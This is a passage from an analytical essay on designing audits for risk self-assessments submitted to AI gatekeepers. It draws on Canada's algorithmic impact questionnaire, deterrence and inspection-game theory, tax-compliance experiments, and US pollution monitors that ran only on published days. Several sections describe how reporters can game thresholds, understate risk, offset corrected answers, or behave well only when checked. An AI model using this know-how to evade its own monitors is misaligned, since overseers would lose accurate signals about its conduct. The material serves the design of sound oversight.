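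Suppose a benefits system scores 55% on risk, which puts it at Level III. With enough mitigation points, it gets the 15% deduction, which lowers its score to about 47% (0.85 × 55) and moves it down to Level II. The system may then decide alone, whereas at Level III a person has to make the final decision. A department that overstates its other safeguards could therefore avoid human decision-making, one of the most important safeguards.

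The level also determines who else reviews the system. From Level II upwards, at least one qualified expert must review it, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary. Level IV requires at least two experts. *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, an undated draft guide from the Government of Canada, shows how the required approvals might also increase with the level. It lists no approval for Level I, approval from a government review board for Levels II and III, and both that approval and specific authority from the Treasury Board for Level IV. A peer reviewer may notice a wrong answer, but if that answer keeps the project at Level I, no peer review is required.

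A department could work out in advance which answers would lower its level, because the government publishes the tool. The questionnaire stores its contents only on the user's computer, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, so officials elsewhere cannot see earlier attempts. An honest team can use this privacy to learn which safeguards would help, but another team could just as easily adjust its answers until the level fell. The design doesn't show that any team has done so.

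Publishing the answers is the main protection against this. Journalists, researchers and people affected by a decision can compare a department's answers with how the system works. Outsiders can't do that for a New York employer that files nothing. The directive is an internal government rule, so a wrong answer brings no fine. The more likely consequences are embarrassment and an order to fix the system.

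Early on, few departments published anything. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a Globe and Mail report that the government had received only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. As in New York, the count alone could not show that departments were breaking the rule, because a department with no new system in production had nothing to file. The same article reported criticism from the communications scholar Fenwick McKelvey, who said that a questionnaire may be a weak way to evaluate a system and that the score leaves room for interpretation. The government has since revised the questions and the scoring several times, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, so scores from different years may not be comparable.

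Independent reviewers with access to a sample of systems could test the accuracy of departments' answers directly by filling in the questionnaire without seeing those answers. Checking the published scores for clusters would take less work. Like launch estimates just under a review threshold, a cluster of scores just below 25%, 50% or 75% would be suspicious, and reviewers could then check whether the safeguards those departments claimed actually existed.

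## How much checking is needed to make honesty pay?

The EU's AI Act sets no audit rate for systems that claim its exemption, and the published accounts of Meta's risk review do not give one. Whether a rate is high enough depends on what a developer gains from a false low rating, what it loses if an audit exposes it, and how often audits detect false ratings. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1960s, mostly in criminals and taxpayers. Their simplest model assumes that people care only about their own gains and know the odds of detection. Real developers presumably differ on both counts, but the model provides a starting figure.

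### The deterrence condition

The model comes from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo applied the idea to income tax in 1972, and Sandmo's *An Evasive Topic* restates the result. A taxpayer who hides some income saves the tax on it if undetected, but pays a penalty rate higher than the tax if caught. Hiding some income therefore pays whenever the tax rate exceeds the penalty rate multiplied by the chance of detection.

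The same reasoning applies to a team that describes its change to an AI gatekeeper. Let *b* be the team's gain from a false low rating and *F* the extra penalty if an audit exposes the misreport. The company audits a share *p* of low-rated submissions, and an audit of a misreported submission finds the misreport with probability *d*. The chance of exposure is therefore *p* × *d*, or *pd*. If the misreport comes to light, the team pays *F* and also loses *b*, because the company sends the change to full review after all. Compared with telling the truth, the team can expect to gain

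(1 − *pd*) × *b* − *pd* × *F*

A self-interested team misreports if this is positive, which is the case when

*pd* < *b* / (*b* + *F*)

Suppose a false low rating saves the team 10 days and getting caught delays it by an extra 30. The company could impose that penalty by sending the team's next three changes to full review, at 10 days each. The threshold is 10/40, or 25%. If audits find 80% of misreports, the company has to audit 25% / 0.8, or about 31%, of its low-rated submissions. These figures are invented, since no company appears to have published real ones, but the table shows how the answer changes with the penalty and audit quality.

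| Extra penalty, when misreporting saves 10 days | Audit rate needed if audits find 80% of misreports | Audit rate needed if audits find 40% |
|---|---|---|
| None | No rate is enough | No rate is enough |
| 10 days | 63% | No rate is enough |
| 30 days | 31% | 63% |
| 90 days | 13% | 25% |
| 240 days | 5% | 10% |

Halving the detection rate doubles the number of audits the company needs, and detection rates may be low in practice. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2010) point out in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* that tax audits often fail to uncover hidden income. A team that plays down a risk without stating anything false leaves an auditor even less to find.

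If misreporting carries no extra penalty, a team that is caught faces at worst the review it would have had anyway, so only certain detection would remove the temptation. Under the AI Act, a provider that corrects a wrong classification on time may face close to no extra penalty, unless the authority can prove that it meant to evade the rules.

The condition also assumes that the team is indifferent to risk. A risk-averse team would stop misreporting at a somewhat lower audit rate.

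### Where the audits should fall

A team that wants to avoid review understates its risk, so successful misreports end up among the low-rated submissions. If a company carefully examines every high-rated change but audits no low-rated ones, the audit rate in the formula is zero. The rate is also zero for any category that the company exempts from later review, as Meta's RADAR system does with the code changes it rates safest. No penalty can deter misreports among these submissions, because nobody looks for them.

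Economists call the general problem costly state verification. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) considered an investor who can learn a firm's profits only by paying for an audit. The firm would like to report poor profits because it would then owe less. If the contract must set in advance which reports will certainly be audited and which never will, the best contract looks much like an ordinary loan. The firm pays a fixed sum in good times without an audit, and the investor always audits it when it says it cannot pay. A claim of high profits needs no audit because the firm has no reason to fake one. In reports to an AI gatekeeper, a low-risk rating is like a claim of poor profits, and a high-risk rating is like a claim of high profits, which nobody would fake.

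Townsend then showed that auditing every such claim can be wasteful. If an audit is certain, a firm that lies about its profits does clearly worse than one that tells the truth. The investor can therefore audit a little less often without making lies worthwhile, and save the cost of the audits it skips. In the example above, a team that misreports when the company audits everything can expect to lose 22 days. The company could cut its audit rate to about 31% before misreporting broke even.

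Later theory supports random audits under very general conditions. It also supports rewarding people whose reports turn out to be true. For a product team, the reward might be credit for the hours it spent answering an auditor's questions. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) study an authority that divides a good among people who all want as much as possible, and that can audit only some of them. The best scheme randomly audits claims above a cutoff.

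Random audits can be more likely for some teams than for others. In the model of Kleven and colleagues, the chance of detection rises as a taxpayer hides more. A gatekeeper could get a similar effect by comparing each description with the code. Suppose it audits half of the low-rated submissions in which the two don't seem to match and 5% of the rest. If 60% of misreports and 4% of honest submissions show such a mismatch, a team that misreports faces a 32% chance of an audit, just above the required 31%, while an honest team faces a chance of about 7%. This works only if teams can't predict which misreports will show up as mismatches. A team that could would make only the other kind and face a 5% chance of an audit.

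Auditing at a uniform rate of 31% might be an acceptable workload for product reviews. If the gatekeeper rated 90% of Meta's monthly reviews low-risk, the company would audit about 500 of them. Including the high-rated projects, it would carry out fewer than 700 full reviews a month instead of 1,800. For code changes, the same rate would mean auditing more than 100,000 of the changes that RADAR has already let through, so targeting the audits matters much more there.

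### The temptation to stop auditing

If the company audits at the required rate and teams respond by telling the truth, reviewers spend time on every audit and find nothing. A manager with a backlog will then want to cancel the audits, and teams that expect this have less reason to be honest.

Game theorists model this problem as an inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to check and the other party decides whether to break the rules. Suppose an audit takes 2 reviewer-days, catching a misreport is worth 50 reviewer-days, and audits find 80% of misreports. If a share *q* of low ratings is false, auditing a low rating has an average benefit of *q* × 0.8 × 50 reviewer-days. This is more than the 2 it takes only if *q* is above 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%.

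A gatekeeper that audits only when it is worthwhile will therefore tolerate up to about 5% of low ratings being false. Above that level, it would audit every low rating, and teams would stop misreporting. Audits would then no longer be worthwhile, so it would stop auditing and the misreports would return. The only stable outcome, in which neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, has about 5% of low ratings false and about 31% audited.

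Oddly, a heavier penalty does not reduce the share of false ratings. Raising the extra penalty from 30 days to 70 would halve the audit rate needed to deter teams, so the gatekeeper would audit half as much. Quicker audits would reduce the share, though. If each took one reviewer-day instead of two, it would fall to 2.5%.

The 5% figure also depends on enough teams having a reason to misreport. If only 3% of low-rated submissions came from teams that would gain by misreporting, the share of false ratings could never reach 5%. Audits would then never be worthwhile, and all of those teams would misreport. This could easily happen in product review, where most changes are harmless.

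*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut, 2009) tested the prediction that punishment reduces inspections and leaves crime unchanged. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) followed with a larger experiment. Over 30 rounds, half of the 196 participants could steal from one another and the other half could pay to inspect them. A theft gained 5 points, and a thief who was caught lost either 6 points or 25. In theory, inspectors should have checked 83% of the time under the light penalty and 20% under the heavy one, with thefts at 50% under both. The heavy penalty reduced inspections less than the theory predicts, and it also reduced theft. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people do not reason as strategically as the theory assumes. Heavier penalties would probably reduce misreports to a company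 too, although its auditors might also check less often.

The gatekeeper can do better by committing to an audit rate in advance. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys models in which the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it. In the example, the company would announce an audit rate slightly above 31% and keep to it even when the audits find nothing. Self-interested teams would then have no reason to misreport. Without the commitment, about five of every 100 low ratings would be false, and audits would miss nearly four of those. The audits would take about 63 reviewer-days per 100 low ratings, much the same as without the commitment.

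The commitment to audit has to last for as long as teams make submissions. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analysed an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period, while the other party counts them. If the inspector commits to the right random schedule, the other party obeys the rules for as long as inspections remain. So if a company allowed itself 100 audits a quarter and let teams see when it had used them up, teams would have an incentive to misreport for the rest of the quarter. Selecting each submission for audit at random, with the same probability, avoids this because the chance of an audit never falls to zero.

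A promise to keep auditing is easy to break, so the company may need to give the job to someone who has a reason to keep auditing. In *Delegation as Commitment*, Mookherjee (1989) recommends that tax authorities hand audit policy to a manager paid under a simple scheme based on publicly observable totals. In the model, this does as well as a binding promise, while a government that kept control and committed itself to the same totals would do worse.

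A company that tracks only the number of misreports caught can't tell how many submissions its auditors checked. Suppose auditors report 10 misreports among 1,000 low ratings. With a detection rate of 80%, they could have audited half of the submissions when 2.5% were false, or a tenth of them when 12.5% were false. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) considers an authority that sees only how many offenders its monitor catches. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that when several levels of effort would produce the same count, the authority can get the monitor to choose only the lowest. Raising the punishment can then even weaken deterrence. A company would do better to check that its auditors complete the randomly selected audits than to reward them for the number of misreports they find.

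### How many clean audits are enough?

A company can also use random audits to estimate what share of its low ratings are false. If the true share is 1% and an audit always exposes a false rating, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean is 0.99 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5% at 299 audits. After 299 clean audits, the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of its low ratings are false.

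If audits find only 80% of false ratings, each has a 99.2% chance of coming back clean and the company needs 373 of them.

| To be 95% confident that fewer than this share are false | Audits find every false rating | Audits find 80% | Audits find 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 7,488 |

These sample sizes assume that every audit is clean. If one finds a false rating, the company needs 473 audits in total instead of 299 to make the same claim about 1%. It also has to choose the submissions at random, since audits of suspicious submissions are weak evidence about the rest. And it has to know its detection rate, which it could estimate by planting submissions with known misreports and counting how many the auditors find.

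Estimating the share of false ratings takes a fixed number of audits, however many submissions there are, but deterring misreports requires auditing a fixed proportion of submissions. A system that handles 300,000 changes could estimate its share of false ratings with a few hundred audits, but auditing about one change in a thousand would deter almost nobody. A small company with 200 low ratings a year could reach the 31% audit rate needed for deterrence with 63 audits, but even with perfect detection, it would need 155 audits that found no false ratings to rule out a false share of 1% or more.

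A clean sample is also not a reason to stop. The low ratings may be accurate only because teams expect audits.

### What teams believe about the odds

The audit rate in the formula should be the rate that the team expects. Sandmo notes that if the penalty rate is twice the tax rate, taxpayers should evade unless they think the chance of detection is at least 50%, whereas realistic estimates of audit rates are well below 10%. Some data suggest that people greatly overestimate the chance of detection, which may explain part of their honesty. Taxpayers in a Danish experiment declared more income in the year after an audit, which Kleven and colleagues attribute to a higher perceived chance of detection.

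A severe penalty does not seem to make people expect more checks. Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, put 675 people into groups of three. In each group, one person could take 1,500 points that would otherwise go to charity. That person knew the penalty but not the chance of detection, which another player had chosen from five levels between 25% and 85%. In the two versions of the game where a player chose the penalty, heavier penalties went with higher detection rates, but the potential takers' average estimates of the detection rate barely changed with the penalty.

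Heavier penalties did, on their own, make people take the points less often. But a company that raises its penalties and keeps its audit rate secret may get less deterrence than it expects. The easiest remedy is probably to publish the rate, along with the number of audits and their findings.

People may not weigh the probabilities even when they have good information. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with a tax authority to send 20,440 small and medium-sized firms letters containing true information about audits, including audit probabilities and penalty rates. Information about audits made firms pay more tax, but not in the way that Allingham and Sandmo's model predicts. Bergolo and colleagues think the letters frightened firms into neglecting the actual probabilities. If developers react similarly, a visible audit programme might work at a rate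 well below 31%, though the fear could fade as teams submit many changes and see how rarely they are audited.

### Penalties that a company can impose

If offenders are indifferent to risk, Becker's model implies that society should check very rarely and punish very harshly, because detection costs money while a fine only transfers it. With a 1% audit rate and the other figures as before, the extra penalty for a wrong answer on a form would have to be 1,240 days of delay, or more than three years. No company is likely to impose that, particularly when an honest mistake can look the same as a lie.

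Threatening such a penalty could backfire. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) models a person who must decide whether to punish while unsure how the law applies. Higher fines may make that person less willing to punish, which weakens the deterrent. A reviewer who suspects a misreport but cannot rule out an error would be in a similar position.

The formula should therefore use the penalty that a team can expect after detection, not the maximum in the policy. If the company imposes its 30-day penalty only when it can prove intent, and can do so in a third of cases, the expected penalty falls to 10 days and the required audit rate doubles to 63%. A discount for teams that own up would change the calculation again. Sending a team's next few changes to full review partly avoids the problem of proving intent, because an unreliable description justifies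 closer checking whether or not anyone lied.

It also matters who bears the penalty. If a regulator fines the company, the team that wrote the description may lose nothing, however large the fine. The company can correct this by penalising teams itself, although an engineer may change jobs before the audit and leave colleagues to face the delay.

When a company certifies its own system to a regulator, deterrence depends on the company's gains and losses. Suppose a start-up whose maximum fine under the EU rules is €60,000 could save €100,000 in compliance work by falsely claiming the exemption. The authorities would have to catch about 63% of such claims to deter the start-up, even if they imposed the maximum fine every time.

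### People who would rather not lie

Many people tell the truth even when nobody can catch them. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, participants privately observe a random outcome, such as a die roll, and earn more by reporting a higher number. The researchers cannot tell whether any one person lied, but they can compare the group's reports with what chance would produce. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and this held even when the stakes were up to 500 times higher.

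Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to be seen as honest. Sandmo adds similar motives to the tax model, in the form of a bad conscience about cheating and social stigma if the cheating is exposed. Conscience deters misreporting even without audits. If misreporting feels as bad to a team as losing 4 days, the expected gain falls by 4 days and the required audit rate drops from 31% to 19%. If it feels as bad as losing 10 days, the team needs no audits. Stigma instead adds to the penalty, so it deters only if there is some chance of exposure.

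An audit rate of 31% is needed to deter teams with no scruples about misreporting, but a lower rate would still deter some of the others. Suppose the longest delay a team would accept to avoid misreporting varies evenly across teams from 0 to 20 days. Without audits, half of the teams would misreport to save 10 days. An audit rate of 10% would reduce that share to 34%, and a rate of 20% would reduce it to 18%.

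The experiment by Friehe and colleagues also suggests that people consider more than their own gain. In one version of the game, the estimates imply that about a quarter of those who faced the smallest penalty and expected little monitoring did not take the money, although taking it would have paid at every detection rate used in the game. Some of them may have held back more out of concern for the charity than from a wish to behave well.

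Developers may be less honest than the participants in these studies. Someone who rolls a two and reports a six knows they are lying, but a team that calls a new use of location data "a small improvement" may not feel that it has lied. Its members also share responsibility, and their manager may want the low rating as much as they do. A company would probably benefit more from its developers' honesty if it asked them specific factual questions.

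## What does tax self-assessment show about claims no one else can confirm?

A specific question deters false answers much better when someone else already has the true answer. Income tax is useful for measuring this difference because a single return can contain both claims that someone else can confirm and claims that no one else can. A taxpayer might report a salary, which her employer has also reported to the tax authority, and cash earnings that only she knows about. The employer's figure is a third-party report, meaning information about the same fact from a source that the reporting party does not control.

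### The Danish experiment

The clearest measurement comes from an experiment that Kleven and colleagues ran with Denmark's tax agency, SKAT, in 2007 and 2008. The sample included about 42,800 people, of whom roughly 25,000 were employees, pensioners or people on benefits and the rest were self-employed. The agency chose half at random and audited the returns they filed in 2007. These audits covered every item on the return and took up 21% of the agency's audit resources for the year. Nobody knew about the audits when they filed. The agency did not audit the other half, even when a return would normally have led to an audit.

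The auditors found that people had failed to report 1.8% of their total net income. The figure was 0.3% for income that a third party had reported and 37% for income that no third party had reported. This self-reported income made up about 5% of all income but 87% of the evasion that the auditors detected.

The 37% figure may exaggerate the contrast. It is a share of net self-reported income, in which losses and deductions offset most of the earnings, so a modest amount of evasion looks large beside the small total. For positive income alone, the rates were 0.2% and 15.8%, still about an 80-fold difference. These figures come from the 2010 working paper. In the abstract of the 2011 journal version, Kleven and colleagues call the two rates "close to zero" and "substantial".

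Kleven and colleagues did not decide at random whose income a third party would report, so their design could not rule out that people with a lot of self-reported income are simply less honest than people with salaries. But the self-employed, who had both kinds of income, failed to report 0.9% of the income that third parties had reported and 11.6% of the rest. Personal characteristics such as sex, age, marital status, church membership and home ownership also explained only about 2% of the variation in whether auditors corrected a return, while the presence and size of self-reported income explained about 17%. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a person with no self-reported income can hide very little.

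As far as the auditors could tell, people declared most of the income that nobody else had reported, although SKAT normally audits only 4.2% of individual returns. This fits the evidence that many people would rather not lie. But the auditors could count only the evasion they detected, so Kleven and colleagues warn that their rates are lower bounds, especially for self-reported income, which leaves few traces.

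### How people responded to audits and letters

The second stage covered only the employee group. About a month before the 2008 filing deadline, SKAT wrote to a random third of them to say that it would certainly audit their next return. It told another third that it would audit half the people in their group. The final third received no letter, so they kept whatever expectation of an audit they already had.

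People who received a letter warning of an audit were more likely to revise their reported income upwards, especially if the letter said the audit was certain rather than 50% likely. Almost all the extra income people declared in the year after an audit was self-reported. Neither the audits nor the letters affected income reported by third parties, because people were already declaring nearly all of it.

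Kleven and colleagues attribute the pattern to the chance of detection. The agency's computers compare every return with third-party reports, so anyone who leaves out a salary is almost sure to be caught. In the deterrence formula, the audit rate and the detection rate are both close to 100%, so even a small penalty is enough to deter. That helps in Denmark, where fines are rare because officials struggle to tell fraud from an honest mistake. An AI gatekeeper with good outside records would also need only small penalties.

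The experiment also suggests that a company should direct its auditors to the answers that no record confirms, although those are the hardest to audit. If the company's own records already confirm a developer's answer about which data a feature reads, an auditor who checks it again will probably add little.

### The American figures

The pattern is similar in the United States. Employers report wages to the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and withhold tax from them. Americans report these wages with 99% accuracy, according to *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* by Johnson, who set up a research programme at the IRS. Where third parties report little or nothing, as with some farm, rental and small-business income, taxpayers misreport about 55% of it. This category accounts for $179 billion, or 47%, of the individual income tax that the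 IRS expected people to underreport for 2022, according to *IRS Estimates a $606 Billion Tax Gap for 2022*, an analysis by the budget research group CRFB.

Withholding tax seems to improve compliance beyond what third-party reporting achieves. The IRS (2024) finds compliance higher when a third party reports the income, and higher still when someone also withholds the tax. In Denmark, people failed to report 0.2% of income subject to both and 2.1% of income subject only to third-party reporting. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from third-party reporting.

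The American figures, including the 55%, are old. They rest on audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, which the IRS projected forward to 2022. The agency announced in 2024 that compliance had held steady at 85%, but that result largely reflected its assumption that people still behaved as they had in those audits. Johnson reports that the IRS delayed an update due in autumn 2025, and by July 2025 the agency planned to publish in summer 2026.

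It also includes an allowance for what the auditors missed, so it can't be compared directly with the Danish rates. *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that this allowance raises the estimate of underreported individual tax from $145 billion to $278 billion. If that is right, even the thorough audits that the IRS uses for research find only about 52% of that tax. At that detection rate, the company in the earlier example, with an extra penalty of 30 days, would have to audit 48% of its low-rated submissions. But the IRS had not analysed why its auditors missed so much, so the 52% is a rough guide at best.

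### How companies in Ecuador made up the difference

When third parties report some items to the tax authority, taxpayers may misreport other items instead. Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied what happened when Ecuador's tax authority began comparing companies' returns with outside data on a large scale. Companies there pay tax on their profits, which are revenue minus costs. The authority could estimate a company's revenue partly from the purchases its business customers listed to claim deductions, but it knew much less about the company's costs.

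In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent nearly 8,000 notices to companies that had declared less revenue than others had reported for them, and asked them to correct their returns. Fewer than a fifth did. Some of the emails never arrived, and the authority could prosecute a company for ignoring one only if it had also delivered a notice in person.

Among the companies that raised their declared revenue, those that had received the authority's own figure added 93 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. But companies also added 96 cents of costs for each extra dollar of revenue. The authority's sample notice describes a company that declared $190,500 when outside data showed $255,300, a gap of $64,800. At the average rates, such a company would add about $60,000 of revenue and $58,000 of costs, so it would pay tax on only about $2,400 of extra profit.

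The authority collected about $2 million because of the notices. If every company in the last two of the three rounds had accepted the authority's figure and changed nothing else, it would have collected $193 million.

Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the added costs were probably false. More than a quarter of the companies that received notices had originally declared no revenue, which is hard to do by accident. The new costs closely matched the new revenue, even when the amounts ran to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The item that companies changed most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is difficult to verify. Some of the added costs may have been genuine, since companies in Ecuador sometimes leave out real costs as well as revenue, perhaps to attract less attention by looking small with a normal profit margin. The authority could not tell which costs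 were false without a full audit.

The researchers had no randomly chosen comparison group. They compared each company's return before and after the notice, which is reasonable because companies that received no notice hardly ever amended old returns.

Canada's scored questionnaire could allow the same kind of substitution. Suppose an outside record shows that a system uses more sensitive data than the department reported, and correcting the answer raises the system from Level II to Level III. The department could then claim enough safeguards to earn the mitigation deduction and return the system to Level II. The system would get no more scrutiny than before, even though the answer about its data would be more accurate.

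Applying the tax evidence to AI gatekeepers is an inference that no one appears to have tested. But a tax bill and a risk rating both depend on one item that outsiders can confirm and an offsetting item that they can't. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that governments might limit deductions to costs they can easily verify. A gatekeeper could similarly lower a rating for a safeguard only after someone has confirmed that the safeguard exists. Honest teams would sometimes wait longer for approval, but only when their rating depended on the safeguard.

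### What the random audits missed

Random audits can also miss whole kinds of misreporting. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined IRS random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for 2006 to 2013. Through most of the income distribution, auditors found that people had failed to report 4% to 5% of their income. Among the top 0.01% of earners, they found less than 1%. That lower figure may reflect misreporting the auditors missed rather than greater honesty.

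Guyton and colleagues checked this against other sources. They found that random audits had rarely detected the hidden offshore accounts of people who admitted to them during separate enforcement campaigns. The audits could also miss income from pass-through businesses, whose profits count as the owners' personal income. Auditors checked whether owners had reported the profit their business declared, but usually not whether the business had declared all of it. A smaller programme that audited some of these businesses directly found that they underreported about 20% of their net income, five times the rate that audits of individuals had found across all pass-through businesses.

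In the original audits, the top 1% of earners accounted for 11.4% of unreported income. Adding estimates of the evasion that auditors missed raises their share by 9 to 33 percentage points. The range is wide because Guyton and colleagues had to assume how much remained hidden, but even the lowest estimate nearly doubles the share.

They stress that these were limits of the audit procedures in those years, not necessarily of random audits in general. They attribute the gap among the richest people partly to the fixed cost of hiding income well, such as setting up a company abroad, which is worth paying only for someone with a lot of tax to save. The richest people also face more frequent audits, which gives them more reason to pay that cost.

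If developers behave similarly, the best-hidden misreports will come from the teams with the most to gain. Suppose an auditor reads the code of the feature that suggests nearby friends, but not the code of the separate service that supplies it with users' location history. An auditor who checked 299 randomly chosen features this way and found nothing wrong would still know very little about data that arrives through other services. A company that tests its auditors with planted misreports should therefore include some that run through several systems. If it plants only simple false answers, it will overestimate how often its auditors catch the misreports that matter most.

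In the same audits, underreporting came to 4.5% of true income and overreporting to 0.5%. Ignorance alone would probably produce a more even split, though optimism may explain part of the gap, and auditors may search harder for underpaid tax than for overpaid tax.

Threats of an audit may also work less well on people with good advisers. In an experiment with about 1,700 people, Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian sent Minnesota taxpayers letters threatening an audit. According to Kleven and colleagues, the effects varied with income and opportunities to evade, and those with the highest incomes reported less income when an audit was more likely. This last result was not statistically significant, so it may be chance. If it is real, one possible explanation is that wealthy taxpayers expect to negotiate with the auditor and start from a low figure. A product team with its own lawyers might similarly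 describe the risk as low and concede a few points later.

### Changing a pre-filled answer

Before people file their taxes, Denmark shows them what third parties have reported about them. By the end of January, the tax agency, SKAT, has received most of the year's figures from employers, banks, pension funds and others. It enters these on each person's return and sends the return out in mid-March. The person can change any figure until 1 May. If she does nothing, the pre-filled version becomes her final return.

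On a blank form, a taxpayer who wants to understate her salary can write down a number that is too low and later say she misremembered. On a pre-filled form, she has to replace the correct figure with a lower one, knowing that the agency has the original. This would be harder to call a mistake, and would probably also feel more like a lie. A pre-filled form also lets an honest taxpayer with a simple return get everything right without any effort.

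The advantage disappears for income that is missing from the form. A taxpayer can hide cash earnings by leaving the return as it is, and a pre-filled form may even help by showing what the agency does not know. The notices in Ecuador had this effect. When they gave the authority's figure for revenue, more than a third of the companies that amended their returns matched it exactly, although the figure left out many cash sales and was probably too low. In the earlier round, when the notices gave no figure, only 6% matched it, and companies that raised their revenue added 36 cents for each dollar of the discrepancy. Companies seem to have admitted only as much as they thought the authority could see.

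Kleven and colleagues did not compare pre-filled returns with blank ones, so it is unclear how much pre-filling adds to the effect of matching figures. American employees enter their own wages and still report them with 99% accuracy, which suggests that matching and withholding account for most of the accuracy.

For AI review, software could fill in "uses location history" from data access records, and a developer who changed the answer to "no" would have to explain why. The company could accept any change that raised the risk rating and send any change that lowered it to a reviewer. The company should also ask whether the feature uses data that the form does not list, because a team could otherwise conceal another data source by leaving the form unchanged.

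Pre-filling can also do harm if the answers are guesses. Suppose an AI system reads a vague proposal and fills in "no location data". A developer who knows this is wrong can leave it uncorrected and later blame the system. The company would be wiser to leave a question blank unless it has a record of the fact.

### Which questionnaire answers have an outside record

The tax evidence suggests sorting a questionnaire's questions by whether anyone else could confirm the answers. No company appears to have published misreporting rates for individual questions, so the sorting below is inferred from the tax evidence and from how software products generally work.

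| Question | Outside record | What the record leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data does the feature read? | Access records from the systems that store the data | Whether it gets more data by another route |
| Which permissions does it have? | The access controls that grant them | Whether it needs them |
| How many people will it reach? | The server capacity the team requests, then user counts after launch | Growth that the team expects later |
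| How long does it keep the data? | Storage settings and deletion records | Whether copies exist elsewhere |
| Does a person check its decisions? | Records of how often reviewers change a result | How carefully they consider the rest |
| Which age group is it for? | Ages on users' accounts after launch | Whether users gave their true age |
| Why does the company want the data? | None, though design notes may contradict the answer | What the company will later do with the data |
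| How could people misuse it? | None before launch | Which risks the team noticed but left out |

A record is most useful if the team cannot edit it. Kleven and colleagues assume that employers do not help their staff to cheat, but note that such collusion is easier in small firms. A team that writes its own access log is like a small family business that reports the wages of its relatives. A log kept by the group that runs the company's databases is closer to a third-party report.

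A record is even better if someone needs it to be accurate for another reason. Ecuador's tax authority learned about sales from customers who wanted to deduct their purchases. Similarly, a team that tells the gatekeeper to expect 900,000 users may ask the infrastructure group for enough servers for five million. The team can't easily understate that request, because the feature would fail at launch.

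Permissions can be stronger evidence than an access log because the system enforces them. A feature without permission to read location history cannot read it through the normal route, so the developer's answer matters much less. This resembles tax withholding, where the employer pays the tax before the worker receives the money.

Several of these records do not exist when the gatekeeper has to decide. Before launch, the access logs contain only test traffic, and nobody knows how many people will use the feature. Tax authorities have an easier task because they assess a year that has already ended. By the time a gatekeeper can compare the team's forecast with actual use, the feature may already have done harm.

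The team's purpose is harder to check, because it is an intention and may change. The company can sometimes ask about a fact instead. Rather than asking why the team wants location history, it could ask which systems will receive the data. If the team names only the friend-suggestion feature, the company can block every other system from reading the data. The team could still have other plans for the data, but it would have to request new access before carrying them out.

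No access control can do the same for foreseeable misuse, because the answer is a judgement about what strangers might do. A stalker could use a feature that suggests nearby friends to find someone who has moved away, and the code wouldn't reveal that risk. A team that leaves the risk out of its report may have hidden it or may never have thought of it. The company could ask which kinds of misuse the team has discussed, which would at least give an auditor something to compare with the team's design notes. But it would probably learn more by asking a reviewer who gains nothing from the launch how the feature could be misused.

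Unconfirmed answers may matter more in product review than in Danish tax. Third parties report 95% of Danish income, so people can hide only a small part of it without contradicting someone else's figures. A product's risk may depend mostly on its purpose, its users and how people could misuse it, which software can't confirm even if it can confirm every other answer on the form.

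## What happens when the checked party knows when it is watched?

Denmark's tax agency compares every return with employers' figures, so taxpayers gain nothing by knowing when it looks. Most other checks cover only some days or some submissions. If the checked party can predict which ones, it can behave well only for those. The best evidence on this comes from air pollution monitoring in the United States, where the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for years published the dates when many monitors would run.

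State and local governments run these monitors and send the readings to the EPA, which decides whether each county meets national standards. A county that fails faces stricter emission controls and costlier permits for its factories, and may lose highway funding. Local governments therefore supply the evidence for a decision that could hurt them, much as a product team does when it fills in a risk questionnaire.

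### One day in six

Many monitors for airborne particles draw air through a filter, which a technician has to collect and a laboratory has to weigh. To save money, the EPA let many sites sample only one day in six, following a national calendar posted on its website before each year began. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule and $41,000 if it ran every day.

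Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to check pollution on the five days in six when the monitors were off. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning, whether or not the monitor below is running, and measures how much airborne particles dim the sunlight. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. It stayed level across the five unmonitored days and dropped only on the monitored one.

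Little else in nature or working life repeats every six days, so the calendar is the most plausible cause. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, or at sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. At 490 sites that closed, the gap was 2.1% beforehand and disappeared afterwards, because pollution rose on the days when the monitor would have run and changed little on other days. People had apparently been cutting pollution on monitored days rather than moving it to other days.

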